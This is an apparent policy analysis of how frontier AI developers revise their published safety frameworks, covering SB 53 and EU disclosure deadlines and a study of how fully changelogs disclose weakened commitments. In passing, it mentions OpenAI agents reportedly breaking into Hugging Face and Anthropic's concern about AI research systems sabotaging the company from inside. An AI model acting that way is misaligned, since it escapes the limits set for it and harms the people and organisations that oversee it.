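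Neither the edit test nor the commitment test can detect any of this, because OpenAI didn't change its framework. But if the Midas Project read the old text correctly, OpenAI's statement had the same effect as adding "and long-range autonomy" to the trigger for a safeguard, which would be a material change under Zhu's method. If OpenAI's reading was correct, nothing changed. Past practice doesn't show which reading was correct, because no earlier model had triggered the rule.

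The reader test gives the clearest result. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had praised the framework for prominently covering misalignment during internal deployment, but called it underspecified. A reader with that view would presumably want to know that OpenAI considered the protection conditional.

OpenAI disclosed its reading on the day of the release, which is better than applying it silently, but anyone who consulted only the framework would have missed it. On 19 August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still preparing another version of the framework. By then, the clarification had been in a report about one model for more than six months.

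### Readings and facts

Critics raised a similar question in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project both said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models appeared to meet the threshold.

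In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that preliminary evidence suggested its Astra model might meet it. Much of this disagreement is about what the models can do, which a rule on modifications can't settle. But some of it could be about what the words mean. If OpenAI decided that "many" meant at least fifty systems, it would be adding a rule to the framework that would also apply to later models.

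The distinction is useful because developers constantly have to apply their frameworks to new facts. If a developer finds that one model exploited thirty systems, that is an evaluation result, but deciding that thirty is too few to meet the threshold is an interpretation of the threshold. Outsiders need to know that interpretation to predict what the developer will do next time. One decision will often include both, so the developer would have to separate them in its written reasons.

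### Exceptions and small edits

A developer can also leave a rule in place but decline to apply it once. If it skips a promised test before one release, it has violated its framework, which SB 53 already prohibits. An exception that the framework allows is a harder case, because the developer complies with the text while giving less protection than a reader might expect.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to use interim measures without changing the policy's text. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that the company couldn't put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures instead. These could be faster or simpler but had to provide the same level of assurance.

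Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. This shows that a developer can commit in advance to announcing when it uses an exception like this. US securities rules similarly require companies to disclose when they waive their code of ethics for senior executives.

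A temporary edit could have the same result as an exception. Suppose a developer deletes a testing requirement on Monday, releases a model on Tuesday and restores the requirement on Wednesday. Both edits are material under the commitment test. But someone who compared Sunday's framework with Thursday's would find no difference, so the test has to apply to each edit.

A developer that judges each small edit alone can miss the combined effect of several. Google DeepMind's third framework no longer lists the information sources for its monitoring after release. It also refers to an "appropriate governance function" where the previous version named three councils. A company lawyer could plausibly defend either edit as tidying up. Together with the looser research threshold, the edits make it harder for an outsider to tell what DeepMind will monitor, who will decide and when the company will act.

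The commitment test handles this fairly well because a lost detail counts as a change if it was part of the promise. But a developer could delete its "such as" examples one at a time without any single deletion counting as a material change, and the final text might give readers little idea of what the rule covers. Most developers don't explicitly state what level of risk they consider acceptable. Stelling and colleagues argue that such a statement would make weakening easier to see, because it would give outsiders a fixed point of comparison.

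The changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework illustrates the problem over several revisions. The company revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026, then changed the tier for automated AI research again in June and July. Each entry gives a short reason, but the earlier texts have been withdrawn, so outsiders can't measure how far the threshold has moved since December 2025, or even tell whether it has become stricter.

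### Rules for a workable definition

The commitment test is the best starting point for a definition because it covers all four changes of wording without treating every edit as material. It would need more rules for relocation, reinterpretation, exceptions and accumulation.

When a developer moves a commitment to another document, it should have to say where the commitment went. The move should count as a material change unless the wording stays the same and the new document carries the same legal duties. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to link its old audit passage to the compliance framework and identify the details it left out. The rule would create extra work for harmless reorganisations. Developers might also keep more of their promises in internal documents, where a move would go unnoticed.

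A developer's new interpretation of its framework should count as a modification when the developer relies on it to decide that a safeguard, test or threshold doesn't apply, and the published text doesn't clearly support that interpretation. The developer would then have to write the interpretation into the framework. Employees interpret a framework every day, so a regulator could keep the rule manageable by limiting it to decisions by senior staff or a formal safety committee.

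However, this rule could discourage candour. If publishing an interpretation counted as admitting a change, critics could cite it as proof that the developer had broken the old rule. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have been less willing to call its wording ambiguous. The law could provide that publishing an interpretation is not an admission, but then a developer would risk less by writing vague rules and explaining them later.

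A developer should have to publish each use of an exception that reduces protection, naming the commitment, the model, the reason and the expected end date. Publication must not excuse a violation, or developers could break any promise as long as they announced it. The main drawback is that an attacker could learn that a particular model temporarily has weaker protection. The redaction rules could let a developer withhold technical details or the model's name until the exception ends, but the public would then learn of the risk only after it had passed.

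Small changes to a framework can add up to a material one, so a developer should compare each new framework with the last version it publicly justified and, at least once a year, with the version in force a year earlier. It would have to keep every version online, including any that share a version label, and report changes that it made and later reversed. Storing the versions would cost little, but the yearly comparison would repeat explanations the developer had already published. After a year with five revisions, the list of changes could be so long that readers miss the few that matter most.

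## How long the deadline is and when it starts

SB 53 gives a large frontier developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, but doesn't specify when that period starts. On the most natural reading, it starts when the developer formally approves the new text, or when the developer first acts on it, if that happens earlier. The EU Code allows five business days from the day a signatory "confirms" an update, and each signatory defines what confirming means. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires notice before a change takes effect, so people may use a model for weeks before they learn that the developer loosened a rule to release it.

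### Four dates in a revision

Any revision has at least four dates: when executives decide to change a rule, when the board or another authorised body approves the new text, when someone in the company first relies on the new rule (for example, by releasing a model that the old rule would have held back), and when the company publishes the text. These dates might all fall on a single day or be spread over months, and they don't always come in that order.

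A developer can decide on a change, or put it into practice, before the change appears in its published framework, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic wrote version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy after readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, so it must have decided on those edits between 24 February and 2 April 2026, the dates of the two versions. In 2024, it acknowledged that it had replaced the tasks in its test of models' autonomy while the policy still specified the old ones. On one reading of the policy, it should have updated the text as well.

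In February 2026 the company gave its staff a revised policy on reporting violations of its framework, and it posted the policy publicly on 24 March. Employees had the policy 24 to 51 days before the public did, depending on the day in February they received it. SB 53 may not cover that document, but a developer could also give its staff a revised safety threshold weeks before publishing it.

### The start of California's 30 days

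The duty applies when a developer "makes a material modification" to its framework. A decision in a meeting probably doesn't count as a modification, because the statute defines a framework as *documented* protocols, and executives who have agreed on a change haven't yet modified any document. The deadline also can't sensibly start at publication, because publishing is what the developer must do by the deadline.

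Formal approval fits the wording best. Once the board has approved a text, that text is the developer's framework, and the minutes will normally record the date. The start date is somewhat less certain if the board approves a text that takes effect later. The developer could argue that it makes the modification only on the effective date, since it must comply with the old text until then.

If a developer relies on a change before approving it, the 30-day deadline should start when the developer first relies on it. Suppose staff apply a looser threshold to a model while the board is still considering whether to adopt that threshold. The developer has violated its framework unless the new threshold is already in effect, and if it is, the developer has already made the modification and the 30 days are running.

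Starting the deadline only when a developer first relies on a change would be a poor choice, though, because the developer could loosen a threshold in January, have no model near that threshold until June, and not have to publish the change until July.

A court would probably treat the 30-day provision as permission to publish a change later, because it is more specific than SB 53's separate requirement that a developer publish its framework and comply with it. That requirement has no grace period, so it could be read more strictly to mean that the published text binds the developer until it posts a replacement. On that reading, an unpublished rule could never excuse a release. New York and Illinois copied SB 53's wording, so their laws have the same gap.

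The starting date is harder to identify when a developer reinterprets its framework without editing the text. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said that it would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. The judgement takes effect immediately, but the next update might be months away. If regulators treated some new interpretations as modifications, the deadline would have to run from the date of the judgement, because there would be no newly approved text.

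### The start of the EU's five days

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets a clearer starting point. It requires the framework to describe how the signatory determines that an update is confirmed, so the AI Office can know in advance which event starts the five days. The changelog must also give the date of the change, which lets the AI Office check for a gap between the change and its confirmation.

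A signatory still has some control over when the deadline starts, because it could define confirmation as the last signature in a long approval process and start using the new text before then. But signatories also promise to implement their existing framework, and the Code is meant to be interpreted in a way that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A definition that let a company use a new rule for months before "confirming" it would be hard to defend.

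The Code is stricter about the timing of a first framework than of an update. A signatory must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, so the AI Office should normally have the text about a week before release. The Code sets no such interval for updates, so a signatory could confirm a looser threshold on the day of a release and send it to the AI Office a week later.

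### A threshold loosened on day 0

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Its new model scores 60%. On day 0 the board raises the threshold to 70%, and on day 3 the developer releases the model without the extra safeguards. It publishes the new framework and a justification on day 30.

By then, the public has used the model for 27 days under a rule that nobody outside the company could read. Anyone who checked the website during that time would have seen a 50% threshold and might have concluded that the company was breaking its own rule. The table shows the effects of other deadlines.

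| Rule | Last day to disclose | Who learns of the change | Time in use before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five business days from approval | Day 7, without holidays | The regulator, under the EU Code | 4 days |
| 30 days from approval | Day 30 | The public | 27 days |
| 30 days from first reliance | Day 33 | The public | 30 days |
| Publication before the change takes effect | Day 0 | The public | None; 3 days' warning |
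| Publication 14 days before the change takes effect | Day 0, with effect on day 14 | The public | None; the release waits until day 14 or meets the old rule |

In this example, the length of the deadline matters more than its starting point. Moving the start from approval to first reliance adds three days, while replacing the 30-day deadline with one of five business days removes 23. Even four days may be too long if the developer releases the model's weights for download, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

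Another part of SB 53 may require earlier disclosure. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the transparency report due by a new model's release must summarise the risk assessments that a large developer conducted under its framework. In the example, that report would be due on day 3, while the website still showed the 50% threshold. If the report stated that the model complied with the framework, readers would naturally assume it meant the framework on the website. Because the statute's ban on misleading statements covers compliance with the framework, the company would be safest disclosing the new threshold on day 3.

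Developers don't have to publish such a report for a model they use only in-house. They do send officials summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, but the state's public records law doesn't cover those summaries. A long deadline therefore leaves the public least informed about internal use.

### Revisions less than 30 days apart

Anthropic's 2026 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The gaps between them are 37, 27, 27 and 43 days, two of which are shorter than California's limit. These dates don't show when Anthropic decided on the changes.

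At that pace, a developer that used its full 30 days could replace a version before the deadline for publishing it. The developer would probably still have to justify both changes, but it might post only the later text. Outsiders would then never see the rule that had applied for the previous four weeks.

Anthropic avoids this by promising to publish earlier than the law requires. In version 2.2, it said it would update the public text "before any changes take effect". By version 3.4, it had made the slightly weaker promise to share the text "prior to or on its effective date", which lets a change take effect on the day the public first sees it.

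Anthropic presents its Frontier Compliance Framework, not its Responsible Scaling Policy, as the framework it publishes under SB 53. It has revised the compliance framework on a slower schedule. Zhu reproduces the changelog, which dates the four versions to 19 December 2025 and 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026, each more than 30 days after the last.

The two schedules make it harder to say when Anthropic changed a rule. It clarified its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 2 April and apparently made the corresponding edit to the compliance framework on 8 June, 67 days later. If the deadline ran from when the company first adopted the new wording in any document, 67 days would exceed it. Anthropic could answer that the law covers only the compliance framework, which it didn't modify until June, and that a clarification isn't a material change.

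### The change before Claude Opus 4

Even if a developer publishes a change before relying on it, the timing can still raise suspicion. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. They included a security standard that specified which kinds of attackers Anthropic had to stop from stealing a model's weights.

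The revision changed a footnote to that standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences could stop a skilled employee acting alone.

Anthropic called the revision minor and gave reasons in its changelog. For chemical and biological weapons, the danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. For AI that automates research, it was mainly worried about the system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

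One critic had some sympathy for the argument about weapons but not for the one about AI research, because stolen weights could give a thief a valuable research tool. The critic also thought that such a late change suggested Anthropic had not been meeting the old standard, but acknowledged that other companies had made weaker promises on security. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that month by the news site Obsolete, criticised the company more broadly, though it noted that Anthropic had mostly avoided scandals.

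The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove that Anthropic violated its policy. A company about to activate a standard for the first time has an innocent reason to examine its wording closely. To settle the question, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic first had a model that required ASL-3 security and whether its defences met the old standard on that day. A developer may first rely on a security rule before releasing a model, because it has to protect the model's weights as soon as they exist.

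### Ethics codes and drug manufacturing

US securities law sets a much shorter deadline for disclosing changes to a similar document, the code of ethics for a company's senior financial officers. After Enron collapsed, Congress required listed companies to promptly disclose any change to this code or waiver of it. Enron's board had waived its own code so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with the company.

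Item 5.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K implements this and also covers chief executives. A company has four business days from the date of an amendment or waiver to disclose it. The company must give the date, briefly describe the nature of the amendment or waiver, and name anyone who received a waiver. It can post the information on its website instead of filing the form if it has announced in its annual report that it will do so. It must then leave the notice up for at least 12 months and keep the information for at least another five years.

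The item exempts "technical, administrative or other non-substantive amendments". It also covers implicit waivers, in which the company fails to act within a reasonable time after an executive officer learns of a material departure from the code. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that did nothing after learning that its staff were ignoring a threshold.

A deadline of four business days is workable partly because the notice is brief and the company doesn't have to give its reasons, whereas SB 53 requires a justification. A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring a brief notice within days and the full justification within 30 days.

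Drug regulation sorts changes by risk and requires notice of the riskier ones in advance. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a manufacturer that wants to change how it makes an approved drug must first assess the effects. What it does next depends on the change's potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency, as these may affect safety or effectiveness:

- **Substantial potential:** the manufacturer must get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before distributing the changed drug. It can ask for a faster review for public health reasons or if delay would cause extraordinary hardship.
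- **Moderate potential:** the manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 30 days before distribution. It can go ahead after that unless the FDA tells it within the 30 days that the change needs approval or that information is missing.
- **Minimal potential:** the manufacturer describes the change in its next annual report. Removing an ingredient that affects only the drug's colour is one example.

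The middle category has the same 30-day period as SB 53, but it runs before the change instead of after it. Certain moderate changes, including new controls that give more assurance of quality, are exempt from this wait, and the manufacturer can distribute the drug as soon as the FDA receives its notice.

This system, like the nuclear rules on changes, depends on an agency with the staff and authority to object. California has no equivalent for AI frameworks. A legislature could still adopt the sorting and the advance notice without requiring approval.

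### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

A developer needs time to explain a change accurately. Several teams may have to check the justification, and a careless sentence could be misleading under SB 53. Anthropic's rules suggest that a month is realistic for a serious analysis. Under version 3.4 of its policy, if Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The same version lets its regular Risk Reports describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent developments at short notice.

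Security is another reason for delay. If a developer discovers that one of its protections doesn't work, announcing the replacement before installing it could reveal the weakness to attackers. The developer should therefore install an emergency fix before explaining it.

These reasons don't justify letting developers wait a month to disclose every change. A developer chooses when to revise its framework, so it can draft the justification while the board considers the new text. A planned change to a threshold should be easier to report than an accident, yet SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers can use the redaction rules to protect technical details without delaying the whole notice.

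### Publishing weaker rules in advance

A compromise would require developers to publish a change before it takes effect if it weakens the framework, but let them publish it afterwards if it strengthens the framework. Late notice is harmful mainly when the rules get weaker, and a waiting period does harm mainly by delaying stronger rules. A developer could also release a model during the notice period if the model met the old rule.

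A 14-day notice period would have delayed the narrower security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy until 28 May 2025. Anthropic could then have released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May only if it met the old standard. Otherwise, it would have had to wait six more days, or 22 days under a 30-day notice period. Either period would have given outsiders time to ask whether Anthropic met the old standard, but Anthropic would not have had to answer.

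The rule works well for version 3.2, which let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, because nobody would have gained from delaying that change. The rule is harder to apply to version 3.1. Anthropic described that version's changes as mostly clarifications, but Zhu found that four of the five material ones weakened a commitment. Anthropic would presumably have published the changes afterwards, but under Zhu's coding, four of them would have required advance notice.

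Zhu also flagged 54 of 306 changes to existing commitments, about 18%, as having both strengthening and weakening parts. The safest default is to treat a mixed change as a weakening, since the developer can avoid the wait for the strengthening part by making that change separately.

The notice period would have to apply to individual changes, not whole versions. Each of the 13 revisions that Zhu traced in detail weakened at least one commitment, so a rule for whole versions would have delayed every improvement in them. But with separate notice periods, a developer might have several wordings with different effective dates, and its staff would need to know which one applied on a given day. A 30-day notice period would add to the confusion for a company that sometimes revises its framework every 27 days. One or two weeks would be easier to manage.

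Developers would also need an exception for when they urgently need to loosen a safeguard. During a disease outbreak, for example, a filter against biological weapons might block researchers working on a vaccine. The developer should be able to relax the filter immediately if it publishes a notice the same day, limits the change to those researchers and sets a date when the old rule returns. To keep the weaker rule after that date, it would have to give the normal advance notice.

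## How much of a revision readers can find in the developer's own account

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared eight developer accounts of framework revisions with the old and new texts. Developers clearly announced only about a third of the material changes, referred vaguely to another third, and left out the rest. Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. The evidence that developers are less open about weakened commitments than strengthened ones is weaker than it first appears, because most of it comes from one company.

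### What Zhu counted

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, along with nine companion documents and everything the developers had published about their revisions. Five of the twelve (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven had made 19 revisions between them.

Twelve of those revisions make up the main study. Zhu traced them commitment by commitment, producing 710 entries. For eight of the twelve, the developer had published an account of what changed. The other four are xAI's, and xAI published no account of them. Anthropic published redlines for five further revisions, and Zhu counted these as fully disclosed because a redline shows every edit.

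A change was material if it altered a commitment on one of Zhu's six dimensions, such as its scope or threshold. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would learn it. Meta, for example, wrote that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
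- Partly announced: the reader would learn that a commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, had changed, but not how. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" without adding that its reviews would become half as frequent.
- Silent: the reader would learn nothing specific. OpenAI's first framework promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Version 2 has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI mentioned the change in none of the twelve items in its changelog.

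Generic lines such as "key improvements include refined processes" earned no credit. Nor did explanations that employees gave in a personal capacity.

Zhu then calculated two rates for each revision:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate suits readers who need to know what happened to a particular promise, such as auditors, while the lenient rate is enough for those willing to compare the two texts once the developer has said roughly where to look.

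### Anthropic's largest revision

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, from version 2.2 to 3.0, contained 86 material changes, more than any other revision in the study. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and was silent on 27. The strict rate, which counts both the partly announced and the unannounced changes, is 58/86, or 0.67. The lenient rate counts only the unannounced changes and is 27/86, or 0.31.

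Anthropic's account ran to 14,274 words, about three times as long as the next longest. In it, the company explained in detail why it had loosened the promises it used to make regardless of what its competitors did, but it named kinds of change without listing the individual changes.

One of the partly announced changes was to the rule requiring a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic announced that it would now publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but didn't say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger. Readers of the announcement would not have learned that a sudden jump in capability no longer triggered an assessment under that rule.

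Anthropic's account omitted the loss of another safeguard. The company used to promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger protections than its baseline, even though it couldn't yet say exactly when they would become dangerous. Version 3.0 contains no equivalent promise.

Even the strict rate is somewhat generous to developers. Anthropic removed the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights" from its old policy. Zhu first coded this removal as partly announced, then as announced, because Anthropic had said that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Readers of that phrase would know that some promises had become weaker, but they probably wouldn't guess that deleting weights was one of them.

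### Results for the eight revisions

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
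| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Anthropic and Meta account for 246 of the 392 changes, but they don't determine the overall result. When each of the eight revisions counts equally, the strict rate is 66% and the lenient rate is 31%.

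The rates depend more on how finely someone divides a framework into commitments. Suppose a developer rewrites a paragraph containing three promises and says only that it "updated" the paragraph. Counting by commitment gives three partly announced changes, while counting by paragraph gives one. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation for 170 section-level units and found a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. This version is generous to developers because a whole section counts as announced if one change in it was announced. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58%.

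Many of the changes that readers couldn't fully identify were harmless or welcome. Of the 252 that count against developers under the strict rate, 94 added new commitments and 28 strengthened old ones. The other 130 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Developers gave no specific hint of 61 of these, or about eight per revision, and these are the changes most likely to mislead someone who relies on the developer's account.

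The overall rates cover only revisions that developers described in words. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Including Anthropic's redlined revisions would lower both rates.

### Whether developers are quieter about weakened promises

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's latest revision, Meta's, and a small one by xAI with four changes to existing commitments. The overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out. Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings, and without them the share is 70%.

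However, the 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as improvements, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. That would be too generous, because a new commitment might be only that a developer "may" do something, and a third of the additions come from Meta's revision alone. But the two figures are more informative together, because developers have mostly loosened their old promises while adding many new ones.

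Zhu then asked whether developers disclose weakenings less fully than strengthenings. Under the strict measure, readers could not fully identify 130 of 187 weakenings (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The odds that readers could not fully identify a change were 2.28 for weakenings (130 to 57) and 1.08 for strengthenings (28 to 26), a ratio of 2.12. If direction made no difference and each change were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.022).

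The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, which counts partly announced changes as disclosed. Developers were silent on 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings (odds ratio 1.15, p = 0.74). But they only partly announced 37% of weakenings, compared with 22% of strengthenings, so they more often left it unclear what had changed when they weakened a promise.

Even the strict result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the changes in one revision aren't independent. The same people usually describe all of them in the same document. Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids some of this problem, and weakenings were less visible in seven of the eight revisions. But if each revision were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. Four of the eight comparisons also include only two to four strengthenings.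 In Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, for example, the comparison was 77% against 75%, and the 75% is three changes out of four.

Google DeepMind accounts for most of the gap. Across its two revisions, it clearly announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. The other developers clearly announced 59% of their strengthenings and 65% of their weakenings, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepMind's latest revision has the lowest strict rate of all eight, yet DeepMind's account of it did not clearly announce any of the six weakened commitments.

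Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* described "structural secrecy", in which specialisation prevents people in any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. The people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make and may overlook the rest. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why weakenings in particular are hard to find. The other explanation is that organisations present outsiders with a formal structure that differs from what they do, so they describe additions more readily than losses.

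Zhu thinks the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits the second explanation, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the measures they added. Outside DeepMind, the gap is small enough that structural secrecy alone may explain it.

### Prose, lists and length

Readers could not fully identify 61% of the changes in revisions with a numbered list of changes, compared with 70% in revisions with a prose account. Zhu considered all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions "prose". About 13% of them produced a gap at least as large as the real one, so the difference could be chance. On the lenient measure, the two forms were nearly equal, at 29% for lists and 32% for prose.

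Longer accounts didn't clearly do better either. The correlation between an account's length and its strict rate was −0.24, where −1 would mean that longer accounts always had lower rates. The strict rate correlated more strongly with the number of separate items in the account, at −0.58, and Zhu concludes that the amount of detail matters more than the form.

That conclusion is plausible, but eight revisions are too few to establish it. Larger revisions tend to have more items, and the correlation nearly vanishes (−0.13) when one counts items per material change. OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and Microsoft six for 21. Both had one item for every 3.5 changes, but OpenAI's strict rate was 57% and Microsoft's 86%. The content of the items presumably matters more than their number. DeepMind's latest list, at only 358 words, did better than Anthropic's long essay.

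Zhu also traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, to check whether a redline shows every change. The redline marked all five material changes, but the accompanying changelog and version history clearly identified only three. One of the other two changed which internal models a Risk Report must cover, and neither the changelog nor the version history mentioned it.

A journalist found a similar difference between documents on Anthropic's website. The company had promised in 2023 to define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that the main version history didn't explicitly mention that Anthropic had dropped this promise, although a redline linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic responded that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Whether the change counts as disclosed depends on whether readers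 are expected to open the redline. Under Zhu's rules, anything the developer publishes about a revision is part of its account, so a reader who checks only the changelog may learn less than the rates suggest.

### Before and after SB 53

The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. The lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. These figures are not evidence that the law made developers' accounts more complete, but Zhu makes no causal claim because there were so few revisions.

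Only Anthropic and DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Anthropic's later revision was far more extensive than DeepMind's.

It isn't clear that the law applied to all five later revisions either. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that SB 53 covers, but the study examines a revision of its voluntary policy. Because the statute requires a justification instead of a list of changes, a developer could also comply fully and still have a high strict rate.

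### How far to trust the coding

Zhu is the study's only author and had no second human coder. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Three repeat runs by the same model then differed from the codes on 249 entries, which Zhu examined again.

This second look lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because 80 changes moved from silent to partly announced. The shift came from Zhu applying a fixed rule about how specific a general statement must be to count as a partial announcement, not from any change in the developers' documents. A mention of "the ASL-3 safeguard requirements" meets that rule because it lets a reader find the affected passage. A stricter rule would push the lenient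 rate back up. It counts in Zhu's favour that the corrections made the findings less dramatic and that the study gives both sets of figures.

The two other models, also from the Claude family, coded a sample of 50 entries. In 33 cases they had to decide whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, and they agreed with Zhu about three quarters of the time. Their agreement scores, corrected for chance, were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that the measure's inventor considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

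Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, a distinction that affects the strict rate. The models' codes would have given strict rates of 52% and 55% on this sample, against 58% from Zhu's. On the simpler question of whether a change was silent, the models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time. This shows that models given the same rules usually apply them the same way, but not that a human reader would choose those rules.

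Claude may also be biased towards its developer, Anthropic, whose two revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's combined strict rate is 62%, compared with 66% for the other developers, so the results show no obvious favouritism. But Anthropic's true rate could be higher or lower, and only a comparison with human coders or another company's model could reveal a bias for or against Anthropic.

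Zhu's 95% confidence interval for the strict rate, 59% to 69%, is probably too narrow as well, because the formula treats the 392 changes as independent. They come from only eight accounts, so another eight could easily give a result outside that range. Naver's figures may also count some old commitments as new, because the only public English version of its 2024 framework is a summary page that may have left them out.

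Nobody has made a similar calculation for other regulated documents, such as nuclear emergency plans or banks' risk policies. Zhu acknowledges that without such a comparison, we can't tell whether AI developers' accounts are unusually incomplete. A strict rate of 64% might be normal for a company summarising a long technical policy.

Zhu has released the framework texts, the codes assigned to the changes and the software that produces the statistics, and promised to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong. Anyone can recalculate the rates, but a real replication would require recoding the changes. Nobody appears to have published a replication yet, and no developer appears to have published a reply.

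### Falling scores and logs of edits

Another way to assess a revision is to score the framework before and after it. Stelling and colleagues could do this for xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the scoring. The researchers report which scores fell, but not by how much.

xAI's August 2025 revision lowered its scores on five criteria. Besides dropping its promise of outside safeguard testing, the company replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, and now said only that it "may notify" them. The affected criteria cover outside checks on safeguards, outside replication of evaluations, external audits, the escalation of problems and information sharing.

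DeepMind's third framework scored lower than its second on four criteria: risk tolerance, capability thresholds, the monitoring of safeguards, and the bodies that advise and challenge management. The company had defined its threshold for weapons of mass destruction with specific examples, such as a "self-replicating CBRN agent" (a biological weapon that spreads by itself). The new version refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios". It also merges two cybersecurity thresholds, which had included numerical benchmarks, into one.

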